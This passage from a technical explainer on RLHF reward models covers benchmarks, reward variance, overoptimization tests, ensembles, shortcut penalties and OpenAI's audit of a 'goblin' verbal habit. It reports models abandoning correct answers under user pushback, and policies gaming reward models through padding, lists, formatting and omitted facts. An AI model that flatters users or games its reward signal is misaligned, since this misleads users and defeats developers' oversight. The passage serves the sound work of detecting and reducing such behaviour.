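Sycophancy remains common, and the ranking of models depends on the test. Yang and colleagues studied three open models. The final version of OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers under pushback 68% of the time, compared with 46% for Tülu 3 and 43% for SmolLM3, and it also had the highest social score. When users stated an opinion, the models barely differed, and all three sided with the user more than 90% of the time. These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

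Developers of commercial models mostly report progress against their own earlier versions. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Google said Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier Gemini models. Both companies have released newer models since. Their claims suggest that deliberate effort can reduce sycophancy a good deal, but they don't show whether one company's models are more sycophantic than another's.

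## Testing a reward model and tracing its effects

Developers can check a reward model before a training run, during it, and after the finished policy shows unwanted behavior. Checks before the run take the least compute because they don't require training a policy, but they are also the least reliable predictors of how the policy will behave.

### Accuracy on new comparisons

The standard test is pairwise accuracy. Developers set aside some comparisons before training and later count how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. The held-out comparisons usually come from the same raters as the training data, so the test counts the reward model as correct when it repeats those raters' mistakes.

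Benchmarks reduce this problem by using answers whose quality someone can check. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench from 2024. The highest average was 84.1, from an 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose scores varied a good deal between the six parts of the test:

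| Part | What the reward model has to favor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | An answer to the question the user asked | 98.4 |
| Safety | Refusing or complying, whichever is appropriate | 96.7 |
| Factuality | An answer without invented facts | 84.6 |
| Ties | Any of several right answers over every wrong one | 81.2 |
| Math | The right result | 77.6 |
| Precise instructions | An answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |

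The part on ties uses questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model loses points there if its scores for "red" and "green" differ by more than its scores for a right answer and a wrong one, because training would then push the policy toward one color.

A year later, the same model still had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the models in *Skill-RM* (2026) that output a single number. RM-Bench, an older benchmark, is nearly solved. It tests whether a reward model detects small errors regardless of style, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists another version of the Skywork model at 96.0 on average and 93.5 on the hard pairs. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 42.1 on the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it rewarded the formatting.

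### Why accuracy predicts the policy poorly

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict how well reward models select answers. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The average quality of each model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in best-of-n sampling.

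The benchmark score was a much rougher guide for reinforcement learning. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with PPO 17 times, each time with a different reward model. Very poor reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave about equally good ones, roughly matching a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These were built on a different starting model from the policy; for example, the reward model was built on Meta's Llama Instruct and the policy on Tülu 3. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

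Other groups had already found weak links between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation and shows that equally accurate reward models can produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the trained policy's performance. That can happen when developers tune their models to a benchmark until the remaining differences in score mean little.

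One problem with benchmarks is that their answers come from many different models, while in training the reward model scores only one policy's answers. Accuracy on the policy's answers is called *on-policy accuracy*, and accuracy on answers from elsewhere is *off-policy accuracy*. A reward model may be very good at telling a strong model's answer from a weak model's but poor at ranking four similar summaries by the same policy. Even perfect on-policy accuracy at the start wouldn't guarantee accuracy later, since the policy's answers change as it trains.

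### Designing a test around overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of test show how a reward model will behave when a policy is optimized against it. They used mathematics problems, where correctness can stand in for the gold reward and doesn't depend on subjective judgment.

They first measured the pressure effect directly. A policy wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, and a reward model picked the best of n. As n grows, the reward model's scores follow one curve, g, and the true quality of its picks follows another, f. Kim and colleagues fitted both with the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues and defined the degree of overoptimization as

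γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

γ is the area between the two curves divided by the area under f. Both areas run from zero to the largest distance from the initial policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. Across 14 reward models, γ was closely related to best-of-64 results and explained over 70% of the variation in results after PPO.

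Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model, which is too expensive for routine use. Kim and colleagues therefore tried 16 cheaper tests to see which ones tracked it. The table gives the share of the variation in γ that some of these tests explained, for one of the two policies they used:

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% |
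| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 18% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restylings of one GPT-4o answer | 21% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 92% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The first row describes the mathematics section of the original RewardBench. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens because they skipped steps, while machine-written ones averaged 407. A reward model could score well by responding to length or style without checking any mathematics. The other rows favor several answers per problem, written by many different models. Restyling one answer three times adds little because all three versions contain the same mistake.

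Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing whichever test tracks γ most closely. The test that best predicted PPO results explained over 83% of their variation, but one of the tests closest to γ explained only 74%. Because γ comes from best-of-n, a test tuned to it may fit best-of-n too closely to predict PPO well. The scoring method matters for the same reason. Tests that required every correct answer to outscore every wrong one tracked best-of-n well, but tests that averaged over all the pairs predicted PPO better.

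With only 14 reward models, small differences between tests could be due to chance. The team repeated part of the work on code and safety with nine reward models and predicted results better than existing benchmarks did. However, the safety results were noisy, and the team checked only best-of-16. The advice on choosing answers probably holds beyond mathematics, but the exact percentages may not.

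A newer proposal, *Whether or Where?* (2026), focuses on the high-scoring answers that selection will pick. It uses a small set of audited answers to estimate how true quality changes with an answer's rank by score, and from this decides when best-of-n should stop sampling. If the answers in the top 1% by score are no better than those in the top 10%, increasing n wastes computation or makes the selected answer worse.

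### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy gradient methods also use the gaps between them. The four summaries of the beach post scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 1.0, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.375. A second reward model might score them 1.10, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95. The order is the same, so the accuracy is the same, but the variance is 100 times smaller.

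Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* in this way, over all the answers a policy might give to a prompt:

Var = average of (r(x, y) − average score)²

It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. When the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, every advantage is close to zero and the parameters barely move. One might hope that training would speed up after a slow start. Razin and colleagues proved that it can't do so quickly, because low variance also flattens the higher-order slopes of the objective. The time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the gold reward, is at least proportional to

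1 / Var^(1/3)

A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on preferences that ArmoRM had labeled. The five differed in how many of their training prompts came with pairs of answers from the policy itself. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so that it ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. They then put all the scores on a common scale.

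| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team used RLOO to train the policy three times against each of these reward models. Training against the perfectly accurate model with a variance of 0.111 raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training against less accurate models from a group with on-policy accuracies of 59% to 66%. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training against one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

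After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful. They come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so we can't tell from their ranking which of the two mattered. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy can relate differently to improvement in other collections of reward models. The compressed model is still good evidence for the main claim, because its only defect was the lack of separation between answers.

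The experiment also ran for six epochs at most, and short runs favor reward models that move the policy quickly. Accuracy matters more later in training. When the team trained for long enough against a learned reward model, the gold reward leveled off sooner than it did with the true reward, and could fall because of reward hacking. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. The gold reward itself came from a model, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of the answers.

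A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4. It produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in the gold reward. A developer therefore needs a reward model with both high variance and high accuracy, and has to measure both on the policy that will be trained.

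Reward variance can be estimated with little compute by sampling perhaps ten answers to each of a few hundred training prompts, scoring them, and averaging the variance within each prompt. If a reward model's variance is very low compared with other candidates on the same scale, training will probably be slow. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't fix this, because the noise grows just as much, and rescaling didn't change the trends in Razin and colleagues' early tests. Reward variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one.

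### Which errors do damage

An accuracy score also weights every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same Princeton group, show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors hardly matter and a few even help.

In the simple policies they analyze, the log-odds of an answer y grow at a rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

An answer that scores below the policy's average usually loses probability, so scoring it −0.5 instead of −0.8 changes little. An error also has little effect at first when the policy's probability of writing the answer, π(y), is tiny.

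The reward model errors that help training involve mediocre answers. Suppose the policy gives an excellent answer worth 1 in 1% of cases, a decent one worth 0.8 in 20%, and bad ones worth −1 otherwise. The average score is −0.62. The decent answer's probability grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.28, and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016. The decent answer soon dominates, and the policy can stay near it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the decent answer −1, its probability would fall and the excellent answer would gain probability instead. Giving a bad but common answer a middling score has the opposite effect, and can slow training even if it never causes reward hacking.

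Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted the gain in gold reward. The adjusted measure usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. As of April 2026, even measures designed for policy gradient methods couldn't reliably predict which reward model would work best.

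Better predictions may be possible for narrower uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model fits individual users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. On one benchmark, a score that required sound reasons as well as the right choice correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, while the right choice alone was a weak predictor. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason will presumably pick wrongly once the policy learns to produce answers that fit that reason. Ordinary reward models can't be checked this way because they output only a number.

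For now, the most informative test before a full run is to train the actual policy briefly with each candidate reward model and have people compare the results. Developers can first narrow the candidates by accuracy and variance.

### Watching the run

During training, the reward model's average score is easy to track but a poor guide to when to stop, because it usually keeps rising after other evaluations have peaked, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 9*. Developers therefore need to watch other signals too.

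The patterns in this table follow from how the training works. Developers have to get exact thresholds from their own earlier runs, because the peak varies with the reward model and the method.

| Signal | Pause the run when | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | It keeps rising, or jumps, with no gain in independent evaluations | The evaluations are too small to detect a gain |
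| Answer length | Answers grow, and scores no longer improve among answers of similar length | The new prompts need longer answers |
| Spread of scores within a prompt | It falls close to zero, or a few answers score far above all the others | The policy now answers those prompts well |
| Second reward model | Its score levels off or falls while the training score rises | The second model is poor on these prompts |
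| Fresh human comparisons | People prefer an earlier checkpoint | The difference is within sampling error |

The second reward model has to learn from separate data, as in the 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, tracked scores on both its training prompts and a separate set. The same reward model produced both sets of scores, so neither could reveal that model's errors.

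They had better evidence from Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of difficult chat requests. They made RLHF the last training stage, partly to limit how long the policy could exploit the reward model, and stopped at step 29. By then, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard had risen from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. Its scores for mathematics and instruction following had moved by no more than 1.3 points, so the gains in chat did little harm to either.

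Their abandoned runs showed warning signs. When they trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model couldn't score such varied prompts reliably. Training on an unfiltered set of simpler prompts made coding and instruction following worse. In both cases they used the same reward model that later worked well, so testing it without these prompts would have missed the problem.

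Averages can also hide problems. Suppose 99% of answers score 1 and the other 1% score 10. The mean is only 1.09, but the few high-scoring answers have by far the largest advantages and will shape the next updates. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using 2,000 unseen prompts every 300 steps. Most developers have no gold reward to score that many answers with, but they can still read the highest-scoring answers at each checkpoint, where a new way of exploiting the reward model is most likely to appear first.

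Human comparisons are the slowest signal, and small samples are easy to misread. If people compare the current checkpoint with an earlier one on 100 prompts and have no preference, the win rate will often fall between 40% and 60%. With 400 prompts, the range narrows to 45% to 55%. The raters should be different people from those who labeled the training data and should have time to check facts, since quick approval ratings did not reveal GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

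### When an improving policy makes the checker look worse

Developers may also retest the reward model on fresh answers during the run and retrain it when its accuracy drops. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* how this can go wrong when a scorer checks only one requirement.

One example uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An answer succeeds if it is correct and in the required format, and one scorer checks only the format. The scorer's result is how often a successful answer gets a higher format score than a failed one, counting ties as half. As the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, the format scorer's result fell from 0.92 to 0.51, barely better than chance.

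The scorer hadn't got worse. At first, most failed answers had the wrong format, and it caught them. The trained policy almost always used the right format, so nearly all its remaining failures were wrong answers in perfect formatting, which a format checker can't detect. If q is the share of failures that already have the right format, a perfect format checker gets

1 − q/2

This is 0.92 when q is 0.16 and 0.52 when q is 0.96. The real scorer stayed above 0.99 throughout when tested only against badly formatted answers.

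A developer who trusts the falling number might retrain the scorer on new answers, which include almost no formatting failures. In a separate experiment with a scorer for heart recordings, this kind of retraining made the scorer worse at its task and let more violations through. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each scorer on the failures it is supposed to catch and keeping old examples of those failures in its training data.

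Their result applies to scorers for separate requirements, but a similar problem arises with a single reward model for overall quality. As the policy's answers become more alike, they get harder to rank, so accuracy on fresh answers can fall even if the reward model is as good as before. Rescoring a fixed set of older comparisons at each checkpoint helps to distinguish a worse reward model from harder comparisons.

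### Tracing a habit back to its reward

Some effects of a reward signal only become visible after the model is released. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually well-documented case, in which the company's models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. This did not seem very alarming at the time, but the increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

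At the time, ChatGPT offered several personalities, including a "Nerdy" one whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt could explain some of this, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers with either word higher than answers to the same problem with neither.

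Someone with access to the rollouts and the reward signals could repeat the comparison for any suspicious habit:

1. Count how often the habit appears in each released version, as a share of responses.
2. Break the counts down by system prompt, product and type of request, and look for a group with far more than its share.
3. Collect rollouts from training and sort the answers to each prompt into those with the habit and those without it.
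4. Score both groups with every reward signal separately, and subtract the average score without the habit from the average with it.
5. Average these differences within each dataset, and record their size as well as how many datasets have a positive one.
6. Plot the habit's frequency over the course of training, both under the conditions where the suspected reward applied and elsewhere.
7. Search the fine-tuning and preference data for the habit, in case earlier models' answers carried it into later ones.

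The third and fourth steps must compare answers to the same prompt. Answers to requests about fantasy games might mention goblins more often and also score higher, so pooling answers across prompts would make the reward model seem to favor goblins when the difference came from the prompts. Scores for different prompts also may not be on the same scale.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But in the sixth step, OpenAI found that mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. For example, if mentions had tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned under one prompt can spread to answers given under other prompts.

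The habit also reached later models through their training data. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Answers from earlier training runs can become training examples for the next model, which then starts out with the habit and produces more of it. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

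### How strong the case against the Nerdy reward is

The audit is good evidence that this reward favored answers with creature words. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI compared several reward signals, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. But the usage figures had already pointed to the Nerdy personality, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

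It is less clear whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or playful writing, which happens to contain more goblins. One could test this by replacing the creature in each answer with an ordinary noun, changing nothing else, and scoring the answer again. If the score drops, the reward favors the word itself. OpenAI also gives only the share of datasets with a positive difference, not the size of the difference, so we can't tell how strong the incentive was.

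The evidence that the reward caused the spread to other prompts is weaker still. Leakage from Nerdy training would produce a parallel rise, but another change in the same run could also have raised both rates. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. It doesn't describe running the direct test, which is to train two copies of the policy from the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins on ordinary prompts.

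OpenAI's fixes don't settle the question either. Goblins appeared less often in GPT-5.4's responses after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that removed the prompt without changing the trained model. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the data, so any improvement could come from either change. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI had to add an instruction about goblins to the model's prompt in Codex.

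The investigation also depended on someone suspecting the right word. A more systematic audit would run the same comparison for every common word and phrase in the rollouts, then check the largest differences by hand. Exhaustive token search does something similar for one-word answers. Counting words would still miss habits that aren't tied to particular words, such as agreeing too readily.

OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward. It could have been a reward model trained on people's comparisons, a language model judging answers against a description of the personality, or something else. If it was trained on comparisons, the raters may have liked the first few mentions of goblins, and new comparisons might correct it. If a language model was the judge, the problem may come from its instructions or its own biases, and collecting more human comparisons wouldn't help unless the judge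 were trained on them.

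## Making the filter harder to exploit

A reward model can overrate an answer because of errors that stem from its random starting weights, because it learned its raters' preference for long replies, or because the policy has begun writing answers unlike any in the reward model's training comparisons. Fixing one of these problems often leaves the others in place.

### Combining several reward models

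An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. The developer then has to turn several scores into one, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for doing so:

mean: R = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

minimum: R = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

variance-penalized: R = mean − c · variance

The variance measures how much the models disagree, and c sets how much that counts against an answer.

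Suppose three reward models score three summaries of the beach post, with c at 0.5 (the numbers are invented). One summary is faithful. Another contains an odd phrase that model 1 overrates. The third is padded, and all three models overrate padding.

| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
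| Odd phrase | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Padded | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.60 | 1.5 | 1.60 |

Model 1 alone would select the summary with the odd phrase. Averaging the models' scores cuts its lead over the faithful summary from 1.8 points to 0.2. Taking the minimum score or applying a variance penalty puts the faithful summary ahead. None of these rules helps with the padded summary, because the models give it similar scores.

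Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't set. If model 3 scored every answer to this prompt 5 points lower, the minimum would always be model 3's score. One fix is to add a small penalty in training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data, changing only the random seed. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model both to label the data and to measure the gold reward. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold reward over a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward never declined as n grew when they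 combined the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum or penalizing variance. When they averaged the scores without a penalty, it declined if the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the minimum score or the variance penalty reduced it, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that it lowered the final gold reward. With noisy labels, the models' disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean but only by about 20% under the variance penalty, as the theory would suggest, so the policy was avoiding answers that only one or two models overrated.

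Four or five models gave most of the benefit, but an ensemble of that size still requires fine-tuning each model and running every rollout through all of them. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute because it attaches three scalar heads to one shared network. In a PPO experiment with a simulated gold reward, it did about as well as three separate reward models.

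*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what averaging reward models' scores can and can't fix. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/λ), which also exponentiates any error in the score. With λ at 0.02, overrating an answer by 0.1 points makes it about 148 times as likely relative to the others. If four models make independent errors of that typical size, their average is typically off by 0.05 points, and the factor drops to about 12.

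They proved that as an ensemble grows, the gold reward of the ideal policy for its mean score approaches the gold reward of the ideal policy for the models' expected score. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. If the models' errors average out to zero, the expected score equals the gold reward and the problem disappears as the ensemble grows, but if the models share a bias, adding more of them only reproduces it more precisely. The guarantee can also be weak for an ensemble of five, because the bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially as λ shrinks.

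### Mistakes that reward models share

How much reward models have in common depends partly on the pretrained models they were built from. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of responses from a helpful assistant.

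On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. When one model picked an answer, models with the same pretraining tended to overrate that answer, while models with different pretraining scored it significantly lower.

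The comparisons determine how a reward model scores answers like the ones raters saw. Its score for a strange answer depends on how the network represented text before it was trained on comparisons, and two reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same representation. This explanation fits the finding that reward models built on Llama and Gemma keep different values from pretraining.

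Ensembles with varied pretraining did better than those with shared pretraining. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with varied pretraining to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, ensembles still did better than single reward models, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking in the policies trained with PPO.

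Some exploits survived even with varied pretraining:

- The assistant began answering in lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data were lists, but after PPO roughly half of the policy's answers were.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

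Every model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores. Disagreement between the models is a fairly good measure of uncertainty when familiar answers are close in quality. But far from the training data, the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, leaving no disagreement to penalize.

Most developers can't afford to pretrain five models just to score answers. Combining reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen would be a cheaper way to get variety, but if they are all trained on the same raters' judgments, they will still share those raters' mistakes.

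### Taking shortcuts out of the score

Developers can target a known shortcut directly. For length, the simplest correction is to estimate how much the score rises with each extra 100 tokens and subtract that amount. If the estimate is 0.2 points, a 300-token answer loses 0.4 points relative to a 100-token one. But longer answers often contain more information, so part of the 0.2 may reflect better content. Balancing the training data by length has a similar drawback. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

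The correction also does nothing about lists, flattery or whatever the policy finds next. Duan and colleagues argue that fixes for one named bias tend to generalize poorly, and in February 2026 they proposed changing how the reward model builds its score. Where an ordinary scalar head works directly on the hidden state, theirs first converts it into a list of factors θ that can't be negative and are mostly zero, then multiplies each by a global weight Φ that also can't be negative:

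r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Training pushes most of the global weights toward zero as well. For example, if a factor responds to long words, and long words only occasionally predict raters' choices, that factor's weight should shrink to nearly zero. Both θ and Φ are probability distributions during training, so the model can also represent its uncertainty.

This design doesn't identify which factors are shortcuts, so a shortcut that reliably predicted raters' choices could keep its weight. Still, it seems to have reduced the influence of length. Duan and colleagues tested it on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is the longer one. Their model's scores had a correlation of 0.123 with length, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model. On the original RewardBench, their model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000.

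The evidence for better policies is mixed. Two 8-billion-parameter policies were trained with PPO and tested on eight standard benchmarks. One policy's average rose by about 7.5 points over its starting model, with nearly all of the gain coming from two tests. The other's rose by about 0.2. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its starting model. One expert preferred the trained policy 52% to 42%, and the other preferred it 50% to 20%. The rest were ties. This suggests the training helped, but it doesn't show that the new reward model works better than an ordinary one, because the trained policy was compared only with its starting model.

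Hong and colleagues looked for the trouble in the size of the hidden state. The score is a product of three quantities:

r(x, y) = |w| · |h(x, y)| · cos ψ

Here |w| is the length of the scalar head's weight vector w, |h| is the length of the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. The length |w| stays close to 1 during training, so training can widen the gap between two scores by turning the hidden states or stretching them. If cos ψ is 0.5, stretching a hidden state from length 4 to length 10 without changing its direction raises the score from 2 to 5. As training went on, the differences between hidden states grew and became more uneven, and the lengths shifted again on unfamiliar answers.

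Their remedy adds the square of the average score in each training batch to the Bradley-Terry loss as a penalty. They argue that this restrains extreme scores, but it's hard to see why it should, since the formula only penalizes the average, and scores of +100 and −100 cancel out. Still, the hidden states did become more uniform in length, and the reward models agreed better with the gold standard on new prompts and on answers from unfamiliar language models.

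A larger test, with 8-billion-parameter reward models and RM-Bench, makes the effect clearer:

| Penalty weight | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

In the easy pairs, the right answer has the fancier formatting, so a reward model that favors formatting does well on them even without judging correctness. The penalty narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs from 41 points to 26. Style affected the reward model's scores less, but the model was no better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones.

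That can still matter in training, because a policy will exploit a reward model's preference for style. When Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, its gold reward stopped rising halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty made the policy's answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7%. The gold reward came from a model, and AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge.

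Sycophancy needs a different tool because there is nothing as simple as length to measure. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates how sycophantic an answer is. They then subtracted the probe's output S from the reward:

new score = R − c · S

They set c so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward did among answers to the same prompt. To test the new score, they asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like the poem in some requests and to dislike it in others. GPT-4 judged how positive the feedback was. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with the ordinary reward model made the feedback depend more on the user's stated opinion, while picking with the new score made it depend less.

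Best-of-32 sampling applies only 2.5 nats of optimization. Reinforcement learning could optimize much further and might exploit the probe by finding flattery it doesn't detect. Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle. A developer who tries this should keep a separate test for sycophancy that plays no part in the reward.

### Limiting very high scores

Very high scores deserve less trust than ordinary ones. A gap of 5 points between two answers predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995%. With one label per pair, the data provide little evidence for distinguishing these gaps, but with λ at 1, the extra 5 points multiply the odds of the policy giving the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by 148. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model can minimize its loss perfectly and still badly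 misestimate the size of the gaps.

One defence is to cap the score. In the earlier example, a good answer A scores 0.54, a mediocre answer B scores 0.36, and a poor answer C scores 0.64 because of its authoritative tone. With λ at 0.02, the ideal policy produces C 86% of the time, and average quality is 0.47. A cap at 0.54 gives A and C the same score. Because the reference policy produced A far more often than C, the ideal policy now produces A 96% of the time, and average quality rises to 0.88.

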